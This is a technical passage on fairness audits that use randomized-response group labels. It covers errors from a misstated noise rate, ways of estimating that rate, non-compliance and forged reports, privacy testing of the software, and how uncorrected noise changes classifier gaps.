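All the corrections above use the keep probability π. If a device randomizes the labels, the analyst can read π from its settings. But the software may have a bug, people may not follow the rules, or the errors may come from another source, such as a data vendor's guesses about people's race. The formulas still produce an estimate in these cases, usually a plausible one.

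### What a wrong π does to the gap

Suppose the lender's devices keep 75% of labels but the lender assumes some other value. The same 10,000 reports then give:

| Assumed π | B's share | Approval rate in B | Approval rate in A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 62.4% | 50.4 |
| 0.70 | 25.0% | 33.0% | 61.0% | 28.0 |
| 0.75 (true) | 30.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 |
| 0.80 | 33.3% | 43.5% | 59.25% | 15.75 |
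| 0.90 | 37.5% | 47.0% | 58.2% | 11.2 |

Understating π by 0.05 adds 8 points to the gap, while overstating it by 0.05 removes 4.25. The weights that undo the noise contain the factor 1/(2π − 1), which grows increasingly fast as π falls towards a half. The factor is 1.67 at π = 0.80, 2 at 0.75 and 2.5 at 0.70.

At an assumed π of 0.70, each report of B has a weight of 1.75 in B's total and each report of A has −0.75. The devices actually keep 75% of labels, so a member of B counts as 0.75 × 1.75 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 1.125 people on average, and a member of A counts as −0.125. The lender therefore subtracts more of group A than the noise mixed in, which makes B's estimated approval rate too low. At an assumed π of 0.80, a member of A counts as +0.083, so a little of A stays in B's total.

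If the lender overstates π, the estimated gap is at worst the naive 8.75 points, which comes from assuming no noise. Understating π can cause a much larger error. The estimated gap reaches 63 points at an assumed π of 0.639, and below that the estimated number of approved members of B is negative.

When the assumed π is close to the true value, each percentage point of error in it moves the estimated gap by about 1.1 points. An error of two percentage points therefore shifts the estimate by about as much as the sampling error for 10,000 applicants, which is 2.3 points. The sampling error shrinks as more people apply, but the error from a wrong π stays the same, and an ordinary confidence interval does not account for it.

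A wrong noise rate does more damage where one group is rare. In the health insurance portfolio of Lindholm and colleagues, 85% of smokers are women, and the discrimination-free price for a smoker is 0.200. If the insurer had labels randomized at π = 0.75 but assumed 0.80, it would estimate claims of 0.192 for male smokers instead of 0.167, and set a price of 0.214 for smokers. If it assumed 0.70, it would estimate 0.041 for male smokers and set a price of 0.129.

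### Tests with a misstated π

Zhang and colleagues used the same simulated policies to test both the corrected loss and the effect of assuming a wrong π. The true π was 0.9, and they assumed 0.85 and then 0.95. Both errors made the cost estimates for each group worse, but assuming 0.85 did noticeably more harm.

They then overstated and understated π by 10% on their health insurance data. The two results differed little when the true π was 0.9 or 0.8 but a lot when it was 0.7, because the factor 1/(2π − 1) is more sensitive to errors in π when π is closer to 0.5. At π = 0.7 the factor is 2.5, and a 10% understatement raises it to 3.8, while a 10% overstatement lowers it to 1.9. At π = 0.9 the same understatement raises it only from 1.25 to 1.6.

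Zhang and colleagues conclude that an analyst who does not know π should choose a slightly high value. This makes prices more stable but leaves some of the noise uncorrected, which moves the discrimination-free price back towards the unawareness price. In an audit, guessing high favours the lender. If the lender assumed a π of 0.9, its estimated approval rate for group B would be 81% of the rate for group A, and the lender would wrongly pass the four-fifths rule.

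### Estimating π from anchor points

One can sometimes estimate π from the reports themselves. An anchor point is a set of feature values at which everyone belongs to the same group. Let w be the chance of reporting any particular wrong label. Among people with features x, the share who report group j is

P(S = j | x) = w + (π − w) · P(D = j | x)

At an anchor point for group j, the probability of belonging to j is 1, so the share of people who report j is exactly π. This share is lower everywhere else. The analyst can therefore pick a group j, train a model to predict from the features whether someone reports j, and use the highest predicted probability as the estimate of π.

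Only women have a degree from a girls' college, so the degree is an anchor point, and 75% of the graduates would report "woman" at π = 0.75. But an insurer cannot estimate a discrimination-free price for these graduates, because there is no data on men with the same degree. Other good anchor points will have the same problem.

Without an anchor point, the method underestimates π. In the lender's most segregated neighbourhood, 90% of applicants belong to B, so 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70% of them report B. If that is the highest share anywhere, the lender will estimate π as 0.70 and the gap as 28 points. More applicants from the same neighbourhoods would not help. The simulated policies of Zhang and colleagues also have no anchor point. Smoking is the best predictor of a customer's sex, and 80% of smokers are women, so the method would estimate a true π of 0.9 as 0.74.

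Random error has the opposite effect, because the highest of many noisy predictions tends to be too high. If the model memorized the reports, that prediction would be close to 1. The two errors would cancel only by chance.

### Grouping and averaging

Zhang and colleagues make the estimate more stable by repeating it on separate parts of the data:

1. Split the records at random into equal groups.
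2. In each group, train a model to predict the reports and take its highest predicted probability as that group's estimate of π.
3. Turn each estimate into the weight that a matching report gets in the corrected loss, which is π/(2π − 1) when there are two labels.
4. Average the weights.

Their proof that the resulting prices are accurate needs two assumptions. Extremely large weights must be rare, an assumption that fails if some groups produce estimates of π close to 1/k, where k is the number of labels. The method's average weight must also be within some distance θ of the correct one. The error bound for a known π then holds with slightly larger constants and an extra term of 4Mη, where M is the largest possible loss and η is an allowance for error in the weight that must exceed θ.

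Averaging over more groups reduces random error but not θ. In the lender's segregated neighbourhood, every group's estimate would tend towards 0.70 and its weight towards 1.75 instead of 1.5, so θ is at least 0.25. With M equal to 1, the extra term is more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The assumption about θ therefore amounts to assuming an anchor point or something close to one.

The procedure averages the weights, but the experiments are described as averaging the estimates of π, which gives a different result. Suppose the true π is 0.75 and two groups give estimates of 0.65 and 0.85. Averaging the estimates would give 0.75 and a weight of 1.5. Averaging the weights would give 1.69, which corresponds to a π of 0.71.

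In the experiments on health insurance data, the estimate of π was too low at all three noise levels, and again with only half of the records. This is expected because the other features, such as age, body mass index and region, are weak predictors of sex. The harm was greatest when the true π was 0.7. Using four groups gave better predictions than two at π = 0.9 and 0.8 but worse ones at 0.7, where each group's data contained too little information. Using features that a neural network had learned from the insurer's data reduced the harm.

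### Checking against a sample of true labels

A simpler way to estimate π is to ask some people for both their true label and their report, and count how often the two agree. With 500 people and a true π of 0.75, the standard error of the estimate is 1.9 percentage points. This adds about 2.1 points of error to the estimated gap and raises its total standard error from 2.3 to 3.2 points. The 500 true labels alone would give a standard error of 4.8 points, so combining them with the 10,000 reports helps. But to reduce the added error to one point, the lender would need about 2,300 true labels, which alone would estimate the gap as precisely as all the reports with π known.

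Chen and colleagues had no one with both a true and a reported group label, so their estimate depended on how well the features predict the group. Comparing true and reported labels for the same people does not have this weakness.

Volunteers are a biased sample because people willing to state their group openly have little reason to cheat the device. Their answers can reveal a bug in the software, but not how often less willing people cheat.

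### People who do not follow the instructions

Most of the evidence on how people behave under randomized response comes from surveys. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) combined six studies in which researchers knew each respondent's true answer. On average, 38% of answers were wrong under randomized response and 49% under other methods. Randomized response did better than every other method in three studies and worse than face-to-face interviews in two. The sixth study had no comparison. The studies counted only people who denied something true, so they could not detect false admissions.

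Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, looked for both kinds of error. They recruited 6,505 people online to play dice games for a two-dollar bonus, then asked them whether they had cheated. In one game, players predicted a roll and then reported whether they had been right. About a quarter of players cheated, which the researchers could calculate from the laws of chance. When asked directly, 10% of the cheaters admitted it. Two common versions of randomized response did no better than direct questions. One of them, forced response, uses a hidden instruction to tell some people to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. In another game, forced response gave a negative estimate of the number of cheaters, which Höglinger and Jann took as a sign that many people had ignored their instructions.

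The crosswise model is the version closest to randomized group labels. It pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in January or February, and asks only whether the two answers are the same. The harmless question replaces Warner's spinner, and the formula for correcting the total is the same. Almost 30% of the cheaters admitted cheating under this version, but so did about 11% of the people who had not cheated. Random answers from a little over a fifth of respondents would produce the 11% figure.

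The false admissions make other evidence for the crosswise model harder to interpret. *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas) compared the model with direct questions on 141 items and found its estimates 4.9 points higher on average. Researchers have usually taken higher estimates to mean more honest answers, but confused respondents also raise the estimates, at least for uncommon behaviour.

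*Accounting for self-protective responses in randomized response data* (2008) models people who always give the safe answer, whatever the randomizing device tells them. In a social security survey with several questions, these people make the number of respondents with no incriminating answers higher than expected by chance, and the model uses this excess to estimate how many of them there are. A lender that asks for only one label can't do this, because the pattern appears only across several answers.

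The effect on the lender's gap depends on who departs from the rules. If one person in five does so, and the lender corrects with π = 0.75, the results are:

| What one in five people do | B's estimated share | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong (the true values) | 30% | 20.0 |
| Members of B tell the device they belong to A | 24% | 18.4 |
| Members of B always report A | 21% | 17.7 |
| People in both groups always report A | 14% | 27.9 |
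| People in both groups answer at random | 34% | 15.0 |

Software that does the randomizing rules out all but the first of these departures because it never asks people to give a false answer, though they can still lie to it. In addition, these surveys asked about cheating and fraud, and people may be more willing to state their sex than to admit to a crime.

### Errors in the true label

The label that goes into the device may already be wrong, as when a form is misread or someone else has recorded the person's race. Suppose 5% of the labels in each group are wrong before randomization. The chance that a report matches the person's real group falls to 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 72.5%. If the lender still corrects with 0.75, it gets a gap of 17.4 points, which is the gap between the groups as recorded. To measure the gap between the real groups, the lender has to know both error rates. Testing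 the device alone would not reveal the problem, because the device still keeps 75% of the labels entered.

### People who decline to answer

Randomized response may reduce false answers more than it reduces refusals. *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* (2019) argues that people only learn how the technique protects them after they start answering, so those who refuse at the outset never find out. This is an expectation, not a measured result.

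Refusals are harmless if they are unrelated to the outcome. Mozannar and colleagues assume that the people who report are a random sample, but no randomizing device can guarantee this. If half of the 1,800 rejected members of B refuse to report, the gap appears to be 3 points, as it did with the volunteers in the previous section.

The lender can see that 900 rejected applicants are missing, but not which group they belong to. The gap is 20 points if they all belong to B, and −4 points, with B ahead, if they all belong to A. Collecting more data of the same kind would not narrow this range. The lender can avoid much of the problem by asking for the report with the application, before anyone knows the decision. Refusals might still be related to applicants' expectations, for example if people with poor credit histories are more suspicious of the question.

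### Deliberate false reports

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) shows that randomized data are easier to manipulate than ordinary data. The analyst scales up each report to correct for the noise, so a report that skipped the noise counts for too much. At π = 0.75, someone who falsely tells the device "B" adds one member to B's estimated total on average, while someone who tampers with the software so that it always sends "B" adds 1.5. The second figure rises to 2.5 at ε = 0.5 and keeps growing as privacy gets stronger.

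Suppose 300 rejected members of A, 3% of all applicants, want the lender to look discriminatory. If they enter a false group into the device, the estimated gap rises from 20 to 26.3 points. If they forge their reports, it rises to 29.3 points, or to 35.4 at ε = 0.5. About 65 forgers would shift B's estimated share by one standard error.

No other private rule avoids this problem. Cheu and colleagues use the earlier result that every private rule for two labels amounts to randomized response followed by further scrambling. They pick m of the n participants at random and have them all send the same label. From the reports alone, the analyst can't reliably tell this attack from an honest population whose share of that label is larger by roughly m/(εn). If the same number of people lied about their labels but still randomized their reports, they could shift the share by only about m/n. With many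 possible labels, the shift from the attack grows in proportion to the square root of the number of labels, which matters more for lists of words than for five or six groups.

The attack also works in the other direction. If 300 approved members of A forged reports of B, the gap would appear to be 9.4 points. Cheu and colleagues recommend enforcing correct randomization, for example with software that can prove to the collector that nobody has altered it. Cryptographic methods that enforce it also help. Neither prevents someone from entering a false label, but both limit each liar's influence to that of one person.

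### Testing the software

The device is the easiest part of the system to check. A tester can feed it a known label thousands of times and count how often it returns that label. At π = 0.75, 10,000 runs should return the label about 7,500 times, give or take 85. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that if all labels are equally likely beforehand, the rate at which the device returns the true label is also the best chance anyone has of guessing a label from one report.

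The same test gives a lower limit on the real ε. Suppose the device reports B in 7,700 of 10,000 runs with a true label of B, and in 2,300 of 10,000 runs with a true label of A. The ratio is 3.35, but part of that could be chance. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) recommends taking the low end of a confidence interval for the first rate and the high end for the second. This lowers the ratio to about 3.2 and puts ε at 1.16 or more, above the promised ln 3 (about 1.10), so the device has failed. Without the intervals, a small test in which the device happened never to report B for a true label of A could imply an infinite ε.

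Coding errors can make a mechanism leak more than its stated ε. *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023) tested version 1.1.2 of the Python package pure-LDP. The package's implementations of the method that asks a separate yes-or-no question about each category did not satisfy the stated ε, and the researchers traced the fault to a coding error. Their test detected the problem only at values of ε below 1, so a tester should try several values. *KV-Auditor* (2025) cites a training algorithm that relied on a trusted collector and leaked about ten times its claimed ε of 0.21 because of an implementation error.

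A bug that weakens privacy also makes the audit inaccurate. If the devices kept 80% of labels while the lender assumed 75%, the real ε would be 1.39 instead of 1.10, and the estimated gap would be 26.2 points.

Testing one report at a time does not measure the total privacy loss from repeated reports. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found that each piece of data Apple collected had a privacy loss of 1 or 2, as intended, but that the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day. A loss of 16 lets an observer's odds about a person's data change by a factor of almost nine million. For group labels, the tester should ask the same device for a report many times and confirm that the answer never changes.

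A tester who cannot run the device can instead use a finished model and its training data. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that mixes true labels with artificial ones, which an earlier version of the model can generate, and measures how well an attacker can tell them apart. In the paper's experiments, this test found similar levels of memorized labels to tests that alter the training data. It can overstate the privacy loss if the artificial labels are easy to tell from the true ones. It also needs the true labels, so it suits a company that holds them but not a lender that receives only reports.

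### Checking the reports

If the lender knows B's true share p from another source, it can solve for π. With two groups and a reported share q,

π = (1 − p − q)/(1 − 2p)

For p = 30% and q = 40%, this gives π = 0.75. But census figures describe residents, not loan applicants, and the result is sensitive to the difference. A census share of 28% would give π = 0.727 and a gap of 22.9 points, while 32% would give 0.778 and 17.4 points. The formula fails when the groups are the same size, because the reported share is then 50% whatever π is.

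The reports also set a minimum for π. In any set of people chosen without using their reports, the share who report B must lie between 1 − π and π, apart from chance. Of the approved applicants, 36.1% report B and 63.9% report A, so π must be at least 0.639. The neighbourhood where 70% report B raises the minimum to 0.70. Assuming a lower value gives a negative estimated count of A or B in at least one set. The anchor-point method uses this minimum as its estimate, which is safe only if an anchor exists.

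Another check is to give a random half of the applicants a different known π. Suppose one person in five always reports A, in both groups. At π = 0.75 the corrected share of B would be 14%, and at π = 0.65 it would be 0.7%. The two figures would agree, apart from sampling error, if everyone followed the device. With 5,000 people in each half, a difference this large is about five times its standard error. The lender can also solve the two equations to recover the true share of B (30%) and the share of people who ignored the device (one in five). The check misses people who answer at random or who lie to the device, because they shift both figures by the same amount.

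If π is still uncertain, the lender should publish the gap for a range of values. If tests and comparisons put π between 0.73 and 0.77, the gap is between 18.0 and 22.5 points, before sampling error. If they only narrow π to between 0.70 and 0.80, the gap is between 15.75 and 28 points. This wider range is enough to show that group B fares worse, but too wide to tell whether a change in lending policy has narrowed the gap by five points.

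## What happens when nobody corrects for the noise

A lender could also skip the correction and train a model on the reported labels as if they were true. Several research teams have done this on purpose, and most found the model became slightly fairer. This surprised people because earlier studies of global differential privacy, where a trusted party adds noise during training, had found that small groups can lose the most accuracy.

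In each experiment, the researchers randomize the group labels in the training data and train an ordinary classifier that takes the group label as an input, with no fairness constraint. They then test it on records with true group labels, so any fall they report in the gap between groups is real.

### Smaller gaps on true labels

Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, compared seven ways of randomizing, including randomized response and subset selection. They randomized four sensitive traits at once in each of three data sets, with a total ε between 0.25 and 50, and averaged the results over 20 runs. On the Adult census data, the models predicted who earns more than $26,000. Men's rate of high-income predictions exceeded women's by 37 percentage points without noise and by about 34 at ε = 0.25. Women's rate rose from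 44% of men's to about 48%, far short of four fifths. The models lost about 1% of their accuracy.

At ε = 0.25, splitting ε evenly across the four traits gives each one 0.0625, and the sex label is then right 51.6% of the time. The labels for sex, race, age and native country were almost entirely noise, yet 34 of the 37 points remained, so they must have come from the other features.

When the team instead divided ε among the attributes in proportion to their number of categories, the gap on Adult stayed slightly smaller at every ε because the sex labels were always noisy. Sex has 2 of the 122 categories, so even a total ε of 50 gives it only 0.82, which leaves 69% of the labels unchanged.

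Makhlouf and colleagues compared randomizing one trait with randomizing several. In one experiment, the gap between groups fell from 23 points to 15 when they randomized only the trait that defined the groups, and to zero when they randomized the other sensitive traits too. On synthetic data, the gap disappeared at ε = 0.1 with one randomized trait and already at ε = 2 with all of them. They recommend randomizing as many sensitive traits as possible. But a model that has lost most of its useful features may also produce a gap of zero by giving nearly everyone the same decision, so a lender would have to check its accuracy.

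### Why the gap shrinks

A model relies less on an input that is often wrong. Take two neighbourhoods of equal size, one where nine in ten applicants belong to A and one where nine in ten belong to B. As in the first section's example, 90% of A and 80% of B repay at a given income, and address makes no difference within a group. Three models that estimate the chance of repayment from address and label, or from address alone, would give these results:

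| Applicant | Trained on true labels | Trained on reports, ε = ln 3 | Trained without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the mostly-A neighbourhood | 90% | 89.6% | 89% |
| A, in the mostly-B neighbourhood | 90% | 82.5% | 81% |
| B, in the mostly-A neighbourhood | 80% | 87.5% | 89% |
| B, in the mostly-B neighbourhood | 80% | 80.4% | 81% |
| Average gap between A and B | 10 points | 7.9 points | 6.4 points |

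Noise cuts the label's effect on scores within a neighbourhood from 10 points to about 2. It also makes scores depend on neighbourhood. Two members of A with the same income but different neighbourhoods now get scores 7 points apart, because the model uses neighbourhood to infer the group information lost to noise. Noise moves the model towards the one trained without labels, which still has most of the gap.

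The middle column assumes, as the studies do, that the model receives the true label when it makes a decision. A lender using local differential privacy would have only another noisy report, and the average gap would then be 6.8 points. A lender that corrected for the noise could instead recover the rates of 90% and 80% and score everyone at their average, 85%, which would leave no gap at this income and no effect of address.

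None of this applies to a model that may not take the group label as an input and has no fairness constraint. Such a model never uses the label column, so randomizing the column does not affect it. American credit law bars most lenders from using the label as an input.

### When noise widens the gap

Makhlouf and Arcolezi (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, work out when uncorrected noise helps. They assume that the model follows the majority: it approves a combination of features and label if most training records with that combination had a good outcome. For applicants with the same features, let m_A and m_B be the number who repaid minus the number who did not, in each group. Among applicants who report B, the model then expects to see a balance of

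π · m_B + (1 − π) · m_A

If A's balance is positive and B's is negative, a model trained on true labels approves A and rejects B. As π falls, the two groups' records mix, but the decisions stay the same until the sign of one group's balance changes. The model then starts approving B if A's balance is larger in magnitude, or rejecting A if B's is larger.

It follows that, among people with identical features, noise never widens the gap or reverses its direction. The same holds for the overall gap if the features are unrelated to group and any bias always runs in the same direction. For true-positive rates, it holds if outcomes do not depend on group once the features are known.

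With proxies among the features, the overall gap still moves in favour of the group that was worse off, but it can overshoot. One of their synthetic data sets does so. In a lender's terms, with 500 applicants in each group and a feature with three levels, it looks like this:

| Level | A: repaid | A: did not | B: repaid | B: did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 240 | 0 | 30 |
| Middle | 170 | 30 | 170 | 270 |
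| High | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Trained on true labels, the model approves A at the middle and high levels and B only at the high level, so it approves 46% of A and 6% of B. At the middle level, A's balance is +140 and B's is −100. Once π falls below 58% (an ε of about 0.34), the model approves everyone at the middle level. A's approval rate stays at 46% and B's rises to 94%, so the gap changes from 40 points in favour of A to 48 points in favour of B. Of the 440 newly approved members of B, 270 would not repay. In the paper's simulation, the gaps were 39 and 46 points.

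Results were better on the real data sets. With only race randomized, the gap between black and other defendants in COMPAS, the criminal-justice data, fell from 21 points to 15. In LSAC, records of American law students used to predict who passes the bar exam, the gap between black and other students fell from 13 points to 9. The gaps moved erratically in the German credit data, which is closest to the lender's case. That data set has only 1,000 people, and its bias did not run in one direction. Women had repaid more often than men among applicants with a poor credit history, but less often among those with a good one.

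A gap can close because one group does better or because the other does worse. On the Adult data, women's rate of favourable predictions rose from 91% to 93% and men's did not change. On COMPAS, black defendants' rate of low-risk predictions did not change and the other defendants' rate fell. Makhlouf and colleagues found that which of these happens depends on how common good outcomes are. If most people have a good outcome, noise mainly raises the worse-off group's rate, and if most have a bad one, it mainly lowers the better-off group's rate. In the lender's case, 87% of applicants would repay, so noise would probably help B more than it would hurt A.

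### Accuracy for each group

Uncorrected noise gives worse results on fairness measures that compare accuracy between groups. Arcolezi and colleagues predicted who has public health insurance in a data set of 98,739 Texans, and found that the accuracy gap between people with and without a disability grew from 17 points to 30. Makhlouf and colleagues found that gaps in accuracy and precision either stayed the same or grew as privacy became stronger, and that noise could create a gap in false-positive rates where the model trained on true labels had almost none.

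In *Randomized Response Has No Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Carey, Bhaila and Wu (2023) corrected for the noise, so their results do not show that uncorrected noise affects groups equally, as the title may suggest. They randomized the outcomes, the features (age, sex and race) or both. To correct for the noise, they inverted the response matrix for tabular data and added the known noise to the model's predictions for images. They then compared how much each group's accuracy changed from a model trained without noise.

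They say that there is no disparate impact if the two groups' changes in accuracy differ by at most 20 points, a limit they adapt from the four-fifths rule and describe as imperfect. The limit is very loose. In their employment data, the model without noise was right for about 59% of one group and 63% of the other, so the difference could not exceed about 13 points unless the model did worse than a coin flip. The largest difference in that data was 8.4 points, when they randomized features and outcomes together at ε = 0.5. On images, the largest was close to 12. Most differences were under 5 points, which is reasonable evidence that corrected training treats groups similarly, but does not show what happens when the noise is left uncorrected.

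### A rule designed to shrink the gap

If noise reduces unfairness, some kinds of noise may do so better than others. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh look for the rule that makes the gap in good outcomes between *reported* groups smallest. Suppose members of A report A with probability a, and members of B report B with probability b. With p as B's true share and q as its reported share,

reported gap = true gap · (a + b − 1) · p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

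Setting a = b = π gives the attenuation factor from the audit. The reported gap can never exceed the true one.

Coin flipping, with a = b = ½, would make the reported gap zero, but Ghoukasian and Asoodeh exclude it because the reports would be useless. They require that both probabilities be at least ½ and that the rule use all of its ε. Of the remaining rules, the best one keeps the larger group's label with probability ½ and the smaller group's with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2. At ε = ln 3, it keeps half of A's labels and five in six of B's, as in the audit section. A report of A is then three times as likely from a member of A (1/2) as from a member of B (1/6), the largest ratio allowed at this ε.

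As ε grows, the reported labels approach the true labels under randomized response but not under this rule, which still leaves half of the larger group's labels wrong.

### From fairer data to a fairer classifier

A smaller gap between reported groups is a fact about the labels and does not make any decision fairer. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh therefore need a link from the training data to the classifier, and they prove one under these conditions:

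- Both data sets have the same group shares.
- Each classifier approves the same share of people as had good outcomes.
- The two classifiers are equally accurate.
- Each is the best of its kind, so that no other classifier that approves the same share has a smaller gap without losing accuracy, or more accuracy without a larger gap.

If two classifiers have the same error rate and the same p, the one trained on the data with the smaller gap also has the smaller gap in approval rates. The proof uses a known result that, for classifiers of this type, the error rate equals 2p(1 − p) times the difference between the gap in the data and the gap in the decisions. That difference is therefore the same for both classifiers, so a smaller gap in the data means a smaller gap in the decisions.

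The first condition fails for the rule the theorem is meant to justify. The rule randomizes the larger group's labels evenly and has the smaller group report truthfully more than half the time, so more than half of all people report belonging to the smaller group (60% in the lender's case). That group's true share is at most half, so the reported and true shares never match. The proof also compares decisions by the labels in each data set, which are the reported labels in the randomized data, so the theorem would limit the measured gap without limiting the real one. Ghoukasian (2024) gave an earlier version of the theorem in the thesis *Classification Algorithms with Differential Privacy and Fairness Guarantees* and acknowledged that a universal statement is difficult because the result depends on the classifier.

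### What the experiments found

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, since they measure gaps using the true labels. With sex as the label and gradient-boosted trees as the classifier, the rule was about as accurate as randomized response and training on true labels, and its gaps were consistently smaller. As ε grew, the rule nearly halved the gaps in approval rates and true-positive rates on the law-school data. On Adult, the improvement was at least 2%.

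Most of the advantage appears at large ε, where randomized response adds little noise but the new rule still scrambles the labels of half the larger group, as one would expect if the benefit comes from hiding the label from the model. The published comparisons do not include the natural baseline, a model trained without the label column. In Chen and colleagues' semi-private experiments on the same census data, a fairness method that used only randomized labels did no better than deleting the sex column.

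For more than two groups, no formula gives the best rule, so Ghoukasian and Asoodeh search for it numerically under a limit on the share of wrong reports. With five categories of race, five bands of family income, or ten combinations of race and sex, the rules they found matched randomized response at small ε and improved on it at large ε.

They also compared the rule at ε = 1 with FairProjection, which adjusts a finished classifier to meet a fairness target. They set the target so that both methods were equally accurate. The last column averages the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates:

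| Data and method | Accuracy | Approval gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, FairProjection | 86.1% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| Adult, their rule | 86.1% | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| COMPAS, FairProjection | 68.1% | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| COMPAS, their rule | 68.1% | 24.3 | 20.2 |

It is impressive that the noise rule matches a dedicated fairness method without losing accuracy while also protecting the labels. But a gap of 24 points is still large. A user who wants a smaller gap can give FairProjection a stricter target and accept more errors, while the noise rule has no such setting.

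The rule was more accurate than FairBalance, which reweights the training records, on bank-marketing data (90.1% against 84.5%) and German credit data (76.3% against 70.4%), and equally accurate on students' grades. Its averaged equalized-odds gap was larger on the credit data, at 20.6 points against 17.2. The bank comparison contains an error, because it gives FairBalance a gap of 8.6 points in true-positive rates but an average gap of 2.3 points across true-positive and false-positive rates, when that average must be at least 4.3.

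The rule can also replace randomized response in the two-step method of Mozannar and colleagues, which does correct for the noise. Over 20 random splits, the resulting law-school models were about as accurate as those using randomized response and had smaller equalized-odds gaps at most values of ε. On Adult, the gaps were smaller at large ε. At small ε the models were more accurate but less fair, which is consistent with the method having to estimate the gaps from noisier reports.

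### What it costs the audit

To correct an estimate of group B's share, the lender divides by a + b − 1. That is 1/2 for randomized response at ε = ln 3 and 1/3 for the new rule, and dividing by a smaller number magnifies the sampling error. For the 10,000 applicants:

| | Randomized response | Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A's labels kept | 75% | 50% |
| B's labels kept | 75% | 83% |
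| Naive gap | 8.75 | 5.8 |
| Standard error of B's share | 0.98 points | 1.47 points |
| Standard error of the corrected gap | 2.3 points | 3.5 points |

With the new rule, the 95% interval for the 20-point gap runs from about 13 to 27 points, and the lender would need 2.3 times as many applicants to match the precision of randomized response.

Designing the rule also requires facts about the groups. With two groups, the lender has to know which is larger, which is usually easy. With more than two, the numerical search needs every group's size and rate of good outcomes, yet the lender is collecting labels to find out how those rates differ. It could get rough estimates from outside data or a first round of randomized reports, but the rule would be optimal only for those estimates.

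A lender that wants this kind of noise in training can add it after applicants' devices send their reports. If the devices use ordinary randomized response at ε = ln 3, the lender can copy the reports and change a random third of the A reports in the copy to B. The copy then lists members of A as B with probability 1/2 and members of B as B with probability 5/6, as under the new rule. Changing the copy causes no further privacy loss, and the lender keeps the original reports for measuring the gap.
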